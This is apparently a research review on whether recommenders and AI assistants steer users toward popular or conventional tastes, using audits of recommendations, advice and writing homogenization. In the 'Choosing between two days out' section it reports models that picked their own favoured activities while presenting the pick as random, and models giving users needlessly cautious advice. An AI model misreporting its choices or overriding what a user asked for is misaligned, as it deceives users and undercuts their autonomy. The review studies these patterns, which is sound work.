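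*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) compared 3,000 users in each of three datasets, on music, films and anime. It divided them into equal groups by how much they favoured popular items. The table gives results for one standard method, which bases its suggestions on the most similar users. Rating error is the gap between predicted and actual scores. Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommended items were, on average, than those in the user's history.

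| Data and measure | Niche tastes | Middle group | Popular tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, rating error (scale 1–5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Films, popularity lift | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Anime, rating error (scale 1–10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Anime, popularity lift | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Music, rating error (scale 1–1,000) | 54.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Music, popularity lift | 52% | 82% | 80% |

In all three datasets, rating predictions were least accurate for users with niche tastes, and the mix of genres recommended to them matched their histories least well. A second method gave the same pattern. Popularity lift was also highest for these users in films and anime, but not in music. Kowald attributes the exception to repeated listening, since the measure counts an artist once no matter how often someone plays them.

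The loss of accuracy was small. For films, the gap between the niche and popular groups was 0.08 on a five-point scale. The push towards popular items was much larger, though part of it reflects what people already watched. A system can't recommend much more popular films to someone who already watches mostly hits, but it can to a fan of obscure ones.

These recommender systems learned from listening records and item ratings, not from comparisons between answers, so popularity bias can arise without preference training. If a chatbot recommends the same famous films to everyone, that alone is not evidence that raters preferred such answers.

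Averages can also hide a mismatch between a user's tastes and the recommendations. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, point out that someone may like both very popular and very obscure items. If a listener's history is half chart hits and half home-recorded folk songs, a list of moderately well-known bands could match its average popularity and contain nothing the listener wants. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of popularity in a user's history with the spread in the recommendations.

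### Whether language models recommend less popular items

Language models seem to recommend somewhat less popular items than collaborative filters. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of items that users liked and asked for 50 recommendations. They compared the first ten with recommendations from older systems. The table shows how many times, on average, users in the training data had interacted with each recommended item, so lower figures mean more obscure items. "New users" are people with at most ten recorded interactions. The two middle columns show the most accurate method of each kind. Content-based methods match items by features such as genre or author.

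| Data | GPT-4 | Collaborative filter | Content-based method | Most popular items for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 40 | 44 | 7 | 138 |
| Music | 102 | 153 | 135 | 348 |
| Films | 96 | 100 | 127 | 182 |
| Books, new users | 38 | 42 | 7 | 139 |
| Music, new users | 70 | 108 | 41 | 364 |
| Films, new users | 103 | 65 | 91 | 198 |

GPT-4's recommendations were less popular than the collaborative filter's in five of the six rows, by a wide margin in music and a narrow one in films and books. The exception was new film users, for whom GPT-4 chose much more popular titles than the filter did. GPT-4 seems to recommend well-known films when it has little information about a user. In books, matching only genre and author produced far more obscure titles than either GPT-4 or the collaborative filter.

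Less popular picks did not always mean a wider range. Across all users, GPT-4 recommended 1,004 of the 2,234 books, while the collaborative filter recommended 1,888. GPT-4's books were slightly less famous, but that doesn't help a reader whose favourite author is not among them. GPT-4 recommended 553 of the 1,862 films, against the filter's 744. It covered more of the catalogue only in music, with 944 of 1,507 items against 831. In Parikh's brand experiment, models also chose less obvious names, but they chose the same ones.

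*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a similar result on a larger set of film ratings. Language models usually showed less popularity bias than collaborative filters, and when told to avoid blockbusters, they picked films less popular than those in users' own histories. The language models were also less accurate. In Di Palma and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was less accurate than the best collaborative filter on films and slightly less accurate on music, but more than twice as accurate on books.

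The accuracy comparison may be unfair to systems that suggest obscure items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) explains that standard tests treat any item the user hasn't rated as irrelevant. If a system suggests an obscure film that the user would love but has never heard of, the test counts it as a mistake. Popular films are more likely to have a rating, so systems that recommend them score better.

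GPT-4 may have recalled some users' film ratings instead of inferring their tastes, which would inflate its scores on films. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that it had memorized about 81% of a closely related film dataset.

Other evidence suggests that language models are better at identifying related items than at matching items to a particular person. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) tested how well models could infer connections from shopping and viewing records. The best models were right 75% of the time when identifying items that people often buy or watch together, but only 13% of the time when picking the item that best matched a particular user, as measured by a system trained on those records. A model may therefore be able to identify which films go with a cult favourite but not what an unusual viewer likes about it.

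Di Palma and colleagues averaged over all users without separating those with niche tastes, so GPT-4's lower average could mean that it serves niche listeners better or that it gives fans of hits more obscure music than they want. Dividing users into three groups, as Kowald did, and testing a language model on each would distinguish these possibilities. The data would also need to include rarer items, because Di Palma and colleagues removed every book, artist and film with fewer than ten recorded interactions before the test, and those are the works that the smallest subcultures are most likely to care about.

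## Audits of advice to people with unusual hobbies, habits and relationships

An assistant that rarely mentions an unusual taste unprompted may still help a user who brings one up. The claims that assistants discourage or pathologize such tastes are about how they respond once a user has mentioned one.

The studies in this section cover days out, personal habits that break a local custom, autism, ordinary worries and relationship trouble. None tests whether preference-trained assistants erode minority tastes across a broad range of harmless hobbies or subcultures, and only one compares models before and after instruction tuning.

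### Choosing between two days out

The closest thing to an audit of hobbies is the Choosing Activities experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026). Betley, Treutlein and colleagues listed 100 things that a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, all legal for adults in California. They first asked each model to score every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer), and averaged 20 scores for each. Then, in a new conversation, a user said the group was split between two activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. The experiment used 10,000 such pairings, so each activity came up about 200 times.

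A random pick should not depend on the model's scores. The table shows the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it. In the last two columns, the model could also use a tool, either a clock that gives the time to a millionth of a second or a fair coin flip.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
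| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without a tool, all four models tended to pick the activities they had scored higher. Flipping a coin removed most or all of this tendency. Reading a clock could have done the same if the models had fixed a rule in advance, such as taking the first option if the last digit was even, but they often read the clock first and chose the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one conversation, it picked Mount Baldy by letting an even number stand for it. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that selected Mount Baldy again.

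Users would seldom learn that a preference had influenced the pick, because the replies almost never disclosed it. Betley and colleagues found many cases where the model chose a favourite in its reasoning and then presented the choice as random in its reply. More reasoning reduced the bias, and the two Claude models showed none at their maximum reasoning setting.

This could quietly discourage odd outings, since someone who proposes one to her friends would lose the draw more than half the time and put it down to luck. But the experiment doesn't show that odd outings are the ones that lose. About a quarter of the list is hunting, shooting, gambling and political events, and other items, such as skydiving and cliff jumping, are physically risky. Only a few are both odd and harmless, among them the Museum of Death, a tour of the graves at Forest Lawn cemetery and a Latin Mass.

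Betley and colleagues say the low-scoring activities tend to be polarizing, riskier or more costly. The correlations cover the whole list, so they could arise entirely from models giving low scores to bear hunts and rallies, even if the models score a cemetery tour and an art museum equally. The scores also don't simply follow popularity, since plenty of people like nightclubs. The team has released its data, so a researcher could have people rate each activity for rarity, risk and political controversy and check whether rarity alone lowers a model's score.

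The models might also have been picking what they judged best for the user. To test this, Betley and colleagues collected a second set of scores for how good each activity is for a user's welfare and reputation. The two sets of scores were similar, so their effects are hard to separate. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the preference scores still predicted the picks with welfare held constant (0.44 and 0.39), while the welfare scores added almost nothing with preference held constant (0.08 and 0.03). Both sets predicted GPT-5.5's picks, and welfare was the stronger predictor for Claude Opus 4.8.

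A tour of a slaughterhouse with a butchery class fits the preference explanation better. Models seldom picked it, and its preference score was low although its welfare score was average. The distinction hardly matters for the friend who suggested it, because she asked for a random pick, and a model that overrides her for her own good steers her just as much as one that follows its own preference scores.

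The experiment tested only finished models, so it doesn't show where the scores come from. Unfavorable scores for butchery classes could have come from the training text, ratings, or written principles about avoiding harm.

### A personal preference against a local custom

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested a more direct conflict between an individual and the majority. Their benchmark, PACT, contains 318,720 short social dilemmas based on two collections of cultural norms. In one dilemma, guests in India usually wait for the host before eating, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, and annotators judged 96% of a sample of 200 plausible.

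On average, the six models allowed the preference in about a quarter of cases. They allowed it most often when it concerned taste, style or identity (29.9%) and least often when it concerned comfort or habit (18.5%). The stakes made hardly any difference, as the models allowed 24.4% of preferences based on minor convenience and 23.5% of those based on serious concerns such as health or privacy.

Individual models differed far more than these averages suggest. Mistral 7B allowed the preference less than 1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini were the most permissive, but Llama's rate was about 34% in one analysis and 74% in another, so the rates depend heavily on the test setup.

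A low rate of approval for breaking customs does not by itself show that models discourage harmless tastes, because a guest who starts eating early may offend the host, while an evening spent identifying lichens offends nobody. The dilemmas are closer to harmless hobbies when both people would rather ignore the custom. Models were more permissive in those cases, but less so than one might expect. In a separate check on larger models, the average rate was 1.9% when only the person acting wanted to break the custom and 26.2% when both people did, so these models still imposed the custom about three times in four when neither person wanted it. However, the models had only two options, and a real assistant could have suggested asking the host.

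Borah and colleagues also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who sometimes chose the custom too. Qwen, GPT and Llama chose the custom more often than the participants did, while OLMo chose the preference more often. Participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country. The models reproduced this disagreement poorly, and the highest correlation between the uncertainty in a model's answers and in people's was 0.24. A model can therefore match the majority's choice without reflecting how many people would choose otherwise.

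Borah and colleagues also compared five of the models with their base versions. Instruction tuning made Llama much more permissive and Qwen slightly more so. It made DeepSeek and especially Mistral more likely to follow the custom, and the paper groups OLMo with them. Llama's shift is evidence that preference training does not always push models towards convention, since Meta says its tuning included RLHF. OLMo was also preference-trained, with DPO, but moved towards custom. Mistral moved furthest towards custom, though its developers describe its tuning only as instruction fine-tuning.

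This is good evidence that the effect doesn't always go in the same direction, but it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the sample answers within any one model, and the developers have published few details about either. Running PACT on each published stage of Olmo 3 would help separate the two.

### Telling an assistant about autism

The clearest evidence that one personal detail can change what a model recommends comes from an audit of advice to autistic users, although autism is not a hobby or a taste. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) began with 12 documented stereotypes, such as the idea that autistic people are introverted or obsessive. For each stereotype, they produced 120 dilemmas in the form "Should I do A or B?". Six models answered every dilemma with and without a statement that the user is autistic, and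 further conditions brought the total to 345,000 answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

Advice changed most in dilemmas about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% when the user did. Averaged over all six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. At least five of the six models also shifted significantly towards avoiding confrontation, staying home instead of going on a date, and sticking with a familiar choice. Mentioning autism had little effect on advice in dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or meanness.

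The dilemmas about familiar choices come closest to the subject of taste. In the original version, a user is choosing a film with friends and could suggest a favourite she has seen ten times or go along with something new. Disclosure moved the advice towards the favourite, and DeepSeek-V3 became nearly four times as likely to give advice of this kind. Such advice accommodates an intense interest, but it also assumes that the user doesn't want anything new, so it could narrow her tastes.

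Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults about how such changes come across. One was furious that a model had advised against asking someone out, and said that answers to autistic users were "more pathologizing". Another appreciated the caution because she didn't want an assistant to push her into burnout. A third said of the advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several participants judged the changes less harshly after reading the model's explanation, and most would still mention their autism when asking for advice.

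Wohn and colleagues also checked whether the models were applying stereotypes. In separate prompts, the user claimed the stereotypical trait directly, for instance "I have poor social skills". If disclosure changed the advice by triggering the stereotype, the advice should have shifted most on the same dilemmas in both tests. The average correlation was weak, from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. The advice may instead reflect a general tendency to be careful with anyone who seems vulnerable, or a guess about what the user wants to hear.

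The paper suggests that RLHF may set how cautious a model is, but it includes no comparison with base models. The dilemmas also lean towards caution, because the user who is unsure about drinks with colleagues already feels drained and the one with a date is already anxious. Some of the advice to stay home may be a reasonable response to those details combined with the disclosure. The same advice would be more worrying if a model gave it to someone who was looking forward to going.

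### Ordinary worries read as symptoms

A model that pathologizes harmless tastes would probably pathologize other ordinary things too. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models reason about fictional people, most of whom have symptoms of a mental health condition. For comparison, it included a man with only everyday troubles, who sometimes feels worried or a little sad, or has trouble sleeping, but enjoys being with others and gets along pretty well with his family.

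The models wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about each person, such as whether they would want him to marry into the family. An AI judge tagged stigmatizing passages in the reasoning, using categories that clinical psychologists developed. Earlier research that looked only at final answers had found no stigma towards the man with everyday troubles, but by this measure the reasoning contained plenty of it. Over 42 answers each, Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags and the other models 40 to 58, although one answer can receive several. Most of the tags were for treating normal behaviour as a symptom.

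In one example, the reasons given for "cautious willingness" to have the man in the family were his "emotional struggles" and his good relations with others. Nothing in his description called for caution. An assistant that reasoned this way about a user who spends every evening alone with lichens might well suggest that something was wrong.

The counts are probably a poor guide to how often users would get such a reply. They include passages that the judge rated as only mildly stigmatizing, and one of the questions asked how likely the person was to have a mental illness, which encourages models to look for symptoms. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, the model that scored best, so it may have been lenient towards reasoning like its own. However, it agreed closely with human annotations on a sample of 100. The research team works for BetterHelp, an online therapy company with a commercial interest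 in how AI compares with therapists.

In the main experiment, the researchers told each model to act as an expert therapist. When they told it to answer as an everyday person instead, it pathologized normal behaviour less, though it didn't stop altogether. This is the most useful result for explaining the problem, because it shows that a large part of the effect came from a sentence in the prompt rather than a fixed feature of the model. The makers of a wellbeing app could produce the same effect by giving their chatbot a therapist's role, regardless of what raters preferred during training.

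### Advice about relationships

None of these studies tests advice about open relationships. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people about their use of chatbots and included a question about non-traditional relationships, but it didn't test the chatbots' answers.

The survey covered relationships, mental health, and gender and sexual health. Of its 73 respondents, 60 were LGBTQ+. Chatbots made it easier for some respondents to explore a minority way of living, and some found them less judgmental than the people around them. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area said she would rather discuss identifying as non-binary with an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than with someone she knew. A gay man used Google's Gemini to think through whether he could be happy with a family.

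Others complained that the advice was generic or superficial, or that a chatbot wouldn't understand their circumstances. Few said they avoided chatbots because of social bias. Among the LGBTQ+ respondents, 60% felt positive about using chatbots and 20% felt negative, but only a third of the transgender respondents felt positive. The sample was small and made up of paid survey-takers, and people can't easily tell whether advice is biased when they see only their own conversations. The survey is still a counterexample to the idea that assistants are always more conventional than the people around their users. An answer that raters from many places find acceptable may be far more tolerant than the views in one small town.

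Chatbots also have a recognizable style when they discuss relationships in general, which could look like disapproval to someone in an unusual one. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum to four small or low-cost models and compared their answers with the highest-voted human comments. The models hedged more, validated the writer's feelings more and used more therapy language. By van Nuenen's measure, the human comments contained about five times as much language urging action as language offering sympathy, while the models' answers contained about four times as much sympathy as urging.

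The difference persisted even when most commenters agreed. On 153 posts, mostly about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, at least 70% of the longer, well-received comments leaned towards leaving, but models recommended it about half as often as people did. If an assistant gives a user in an open relationship a list of feelings to reflect on, it may therefore be treating them the same as everyone else. To show that an assistant is biased against open relationships, a researcher would have to ask it about the same problem, such as a disagreement over holidays, in both an open and a monogamous relationship.

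The forum's votes are a kind of majority rating, and they favoured blunt advice. If raters in preference training shared these voters' tastes, training should have made the models blunter, not more cautious. Their tastes may well differ, since Reddit readers pick the comments they enjoy, while raters judge answers under a company's instructions. Still, the result makes it harder to blame therapeutic language on what most people like. Van Nuenen names safety training as one plausible cause, along with the averaging of many kinds of training text and the general design of assistants, but doesn't test any of them.

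The models also differed in what they labeled a problem. When van Nuenen had the four models sort the posts into 70 categories, they gave the same label to only 17.8%. In one post, a woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on weekly visits to his family. One model labeled this a boundary violation, and the others used neutral labels such as family conflict. Two assistants could differ in the same way on an open relationship, one treating it as a warning sign and the other as background.

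### Distress detection and rerouting

Some complaints about judgmental assistants may have nothing to do with ratings. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Users then complained that the system also rerouted harmless emotional or fictional conversations, and that the replacement model's replies were colder.

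If those reports are accurate, an ordinary message about a solitary hobby could trigger the same mechanism. A user might write that she is "obsessed" with lichens, "can't stop" collecting them and would rather be alone with them than with people. A system that detects distress could flag those phrases and switch her to another model, which could then ask how she is feeling. She would see the assistant treat her hobby as a sign of distress, even though no rater had compared answers about lichens.

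The complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens. People whose conversations went smoothly have no reason to post about it, and those who do post usually can't show what triggered the switch. A colder reply could also come from an update to the model or from ordinary variation between answers. A system that never reacted to a harmless message would almost certainly miss some people in real danger, so OpenAI may reasonably accept some false alarms. But users with intense or unusual interests could receive more than their share.

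The audits in this section can't measure rerouting, because it happens in the ChatGPT product and the researchers prompted the models directly. For the same reason, rerouting doesn't explain the audits' results. Wohn and colleagues found caution in models from six developers, three of which they ran on their own hardware. That caution must come from the models themselves, whether from the training text, sample answers, ratings or safety training.

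A simple experiment could help separate distress detection from a bias against the hobby. It would need four versions of the same request:

| | Calm wording | Wording that suggests distress |
|---|---|---|
| Common hobby | "I spend most evenings on football" | "I'm obsessed with football and can't stop" |
| Rare hobby | "I spend most evenings on lichens" | "I'm obsessed with lichens and can't stop" |

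If the assistant's caution varies with the wording but not the hobby, distress detection is the more likely explanation. If lichens bring more caution than football even in the calm version, the assistant is treating the hobby itself as a problem. If lichens bring more caution only in the right-hand column, the assistant is giving followers of the common hobby the benefit of the doubt.

### What a direct test would need

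A full audit would extend this comparison to a few hundred harmless tastes. Each rare taste would need to be matched with a common one that has similar costs, risks and demands on time. Photography with expired film could be matched with ordinary film photography, and fan fiction about rare pairings with fan fiction about popular ones. People outside the research team would rate every taste for rarity and harm beforehand, so that hunting trips and political rallies weren't grouped with cemetery tours.

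The requests should include practical questions, such as which hand lens to buy, and questions that invite a judgement, such as whether to skip a party for a night of fieldwork. Practical questions are the stricter test because the user hasn't asked for an opinion. If an assistant answers a question about lenses by recommending a more sociable hobby, the wording of a dilemma can't explain the recommendation. Part of the audit could also copy Wohn and colleagues' design, replacing the sentence about autism with one about the user's hobby.

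Scorers would then record whether each reply helped, whether it gave unrequested reasons to stop, whether it steered the user towards something more common, and whether it mentioned a disorder or a therapist. Some scorers should belong to the subcultures being tested, because they would notice advice that is polite but useless. For example, a reply about expired film that explains how to avoid light leaks would look helpful to anyone who didn't know that collectors want the leaks.

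Discouraging replies may be rare, so the audit would have to be large. If 4% of replies about rare hobbies were discouraging, compared with 2% for common ones, detecting the difference would take about 1,100 replies for each group by the usual statistical standards. Testing many hobbies with a few requests each would be better than testing a few hobbies with many, because replies about the same hobby are likely to be similar.

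To test whether ratings cause any difference, the researchers would repeat the audit at each training stage of an open model. They would also need to show raters and reward models pairs of replies to the same request, one that only helps and one that helps but adds a gentle warning. If raters choose the reply with the warning more often for requests about lichens than for requests about football, and the gap in the model's own replies widens at the preference stage, majority ratings would be the likely cause. If the gap is already there after training on sample answers, or appears only in the finished product, developers would have to look for another cause.

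## Studies of users and of what happens to their tastes

Reversed alignment is the prediction that users will come to share the average taste a model serves them. Heavy chatbot use could change how someone writes, what ideas she comes up with, or what she enjoys, but only the last is a change of taste. A lichen enthusiast may start saying "delve" and have a chatbot edit her emails, yet still spend every free evening on lichens. Most research on users measures wording or ideas, which are much easier to count than enjoyment.

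### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence that chatbots change people comes from speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted conversation, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text, for words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do. The latest version of the paper covers 737,083 hours of talk from 824,634 podcast episodes, the most recent from April 2026. To identify the words, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people, and compared word frequencies before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, and others included "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

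People might have started saying "delve" more often even without ChatGPT, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said it anyway. For each favoured word, they took other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, that combined frequency estimates how often people would have used the favoured word without ChatGPT. If the estimate is that 100 episodes in a given month would have contained "delve", and 144 did, the estimated effect is 44%.

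| Podcasts | "Delve", 13–18 months after release | "Delve", by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The effect extended beyond one word. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most became more common relative to their blends, 13 of them by a clear margin. No such rise appeared when the analysis was repeated with various earlier months as ChatGPT's release date.

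To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause this, they had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used a randomly chosen one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When players described pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

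That last figure is the closest the experiment comes to measuring a change of preference, and it concerns two names for the same object within a single session. Yakura and colleagues note that people influence each other's wording about as much in ordinary conversation. But a popular chatbot can push millions of people in the same direction, far more than a friend who says "mug" can. The study doesn't show why ChatGPT uses "delve" so often. ChatGPT's training text, sample answers and ratings could all have contributed.

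### When people notice and push back

Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, argues that small new cultures keep emerging and that people seek distinctiveness. The later history of "delve" fits his point about distinctiveness. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell below the level that Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. They suggest that it fell because people began to avoid the word once the media had made it known as a sign of AI writing, and because OpenAI's newer models used it less.

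The use of "delve" fell below the expected level, which suggests that some speakers were deliberately avoiding it. If they had only stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to that level. This is good evidence that people can reverse a chatbot's influence when it might make them come across in a way they don't want.

However, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept most of their gains, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI. In the guessing game, only 15 of the 496 players noticed the chatbot's pattern. People can only push back against what they notice, and a missing taste is harder to notice than a repeated word. A fan-fiction reader who tires of seeing "delve" in every story may not notice that a particular pairing never appears.

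### Writing that becomes more alike

When people write, a chatbot can supply the words directly. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed over 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2026. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured the variance of the scores, which is low when the texts are similarly complex.

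In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished or rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Measured variance fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. It rose in one of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and source, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts.

The meaning of the texts changed very little. In one example, the narrator of a story is strapped to a wooden chair. GPT-3.5 rewrote the passage under 12 instructions, including "academic" and "plain language". Two of the versions left out the chair, but in all 12 the narrator was still tied up and could twist a little. If someone asks a chatbot to polish a story about a rare pairing, the story will probably keep the pairing but may lose its sentence fragments, which were more common in the fan fiction that models failed to match.

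The rewriting also made it harder to infer writers' traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. The classifiers more often mistook the writers of rewritten texts for older people, men and Democrats. Formality may explain part of this, if the classifiers had learned to associate formal wording with older writers. None of the traits was a hobby or membership of a subculture.

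The same researchers also tracked published writing month by month, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 computer science abstracts and 379,583 local news articles. The data ran from 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for the news. In all three, the variance of writing complexity fell after ChatGPT's release by more than earlier trends would predict. For the abstracts and stories, the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI also helped predict later changes in variance.

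The evidence that AI caused the decline is uneven. For Reddit, the predictive test used 20 months of past values but had only 83 monthly observations, which is little data for such a test. In the news articles, variance dropped when ChatGPT was released, before many journalists could have adopted it, and the detected share of AI text did not predict the changes.

A decline on Reddit could also occur without any human writer changing. Suppose half the stories come from a chatbot and have the same average complexity as the human ones but half the variance. The overall variance would fall by 25%, even if the human stories varied as much as before. To find out whether people had changed, researchers would have to follow the same writers over time and separate what they wrote themselves from what they pasted in.

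### Ideas and stated favourites

The ideas people come up with are closer to taste than their phrasing is. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. They found that different people's results were more alike in meaning when they used AI. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

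The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted the subject than in tasks that left it almost open. It also appeared outside the laboratory, and may continue after people stop using AI. According to PsyPost, the researchers compare it to fixation, in which seeing examples limits what people think of next. That doesn't necessarily change what they like. A photographer who has just read a chatbot's list of project ideas might forget to suggest expired film and still love it.

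In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. They randomly chose which participants received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

Indian and American texts became more alike with AI suggestions, and their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indian writing moved towards the Americans' unassisted style more than American writing moved towards the Indians', though both shifts were small. A classifier identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both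 groups.

The essays' topics are better evidence about taste. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. The table shows what the Indian participants wrote about.

| Subject of the essay | Without AI (24 people) | With AI (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas | 3 (12.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54%) | 16 (44%) |

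All three differences are towards Western choices, but they could easily be due to chance. If three of the 60 people would have written about sushi anyway, there is about a 21% chance that all three would land in the AI group. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the sample is too small for strong conclusions. Even if the AI changed what people wrote, it may not have changed their tastes, since someone who accepts "sushi" to finish a paid writing task may still prefer biryani at dinner.

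The suggestions seem to have affected the detail in participants' writing more than their choices. One participant without AI described chicken biryani in the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had AI suggestions, praised the dish for its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples, so they illustrate the loss but don't show how common it is. For a subculture, such a loss could matter even if nobody's favourites changed. Newcomers to expired-film photography, for example, learn from people who name particular films and describe particular stains, and would learn little from a phrase like "beautiful vintage tones".

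The experiment did not compare versions of GPT-4o from different training stages, so it can't show whether training on ratings caused the suggestions. GPT-4o could also have suggested pizza first because pizza is a common favourite in the English text it learned from. It adapted its suggestions once the writer gave some Indian context, so the bias was strongest when the writer had given the least context.

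### Fans who spell out what they want

Some people use chatbots to pursue very particular tastes. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers gathered the chats between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to the models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. About 34% of the conversations studied involved requests for fiction, and about half of those were for fan fiction.

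Harry Potter, Star Wars and Marvel dominate Archive of Our Own. The most common fictional universes in the WildChat stories were different:

- *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a video game that parodies dating games and turns into horror, with 22,381 conversations;
- *Freedom Planet*, another video game, with 5,204;
- *League of Legends*, also a video game, with 4,514;
- *Naruto*, a Japanese manga series, with 4,342.

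This list mostly reflects a few very active people. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most active began nearly the same story thousands of times over several months. In it, Natsuki, a schoolgirl from *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, unexpectedly goes into labour. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, *Doki Doki Literature Club!* dropped sharply, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* joined the top of the list. But *Freedom Planet* stayed there, so the heaviest users do not account for all the unusual choices.

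The finding that models write a narrow range of fan fiction by default came from a one-line request, whereas fiction users in the WildChat logs typically opened with about 100 words of instructions, so the two results are compatible. One user wanted two characters from the game *Persona 4* as an evil couple, devoted to each other and wearing new outfits. GPT-4 wrote the couple as requested, set the scene in the food court where the game's heroes meet, and included the rest of the group. When people already know what they want, an assistant that follows instructions can write it for them, even if no human author has written that combination.

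The logs are weaker evidence of whether tastes narrow. They don't record what these people read before they had a chatbot, so the user who kept returning to Natsuki may have developed that fixation while using it or had it already. Repetition can also reflect dissatisfaction, since some users seem to have restarted a story until they got a version they liked, then built on it. Because WildChat's users chose a free, anonymous service on a website for machine-learning enthusiasts, they may be more technically minded than most people, or more interested in explicit fiction.

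### Talking about a special interest

Some autistic people say they can talk to chatbots at length about an intense interest without being judged. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, keeping those whose writers identified themselves as autistic. One benefit they list is "Infodumping about Special Interests without Judgment". Infodumping means sharing a great deal of information about something one loves.

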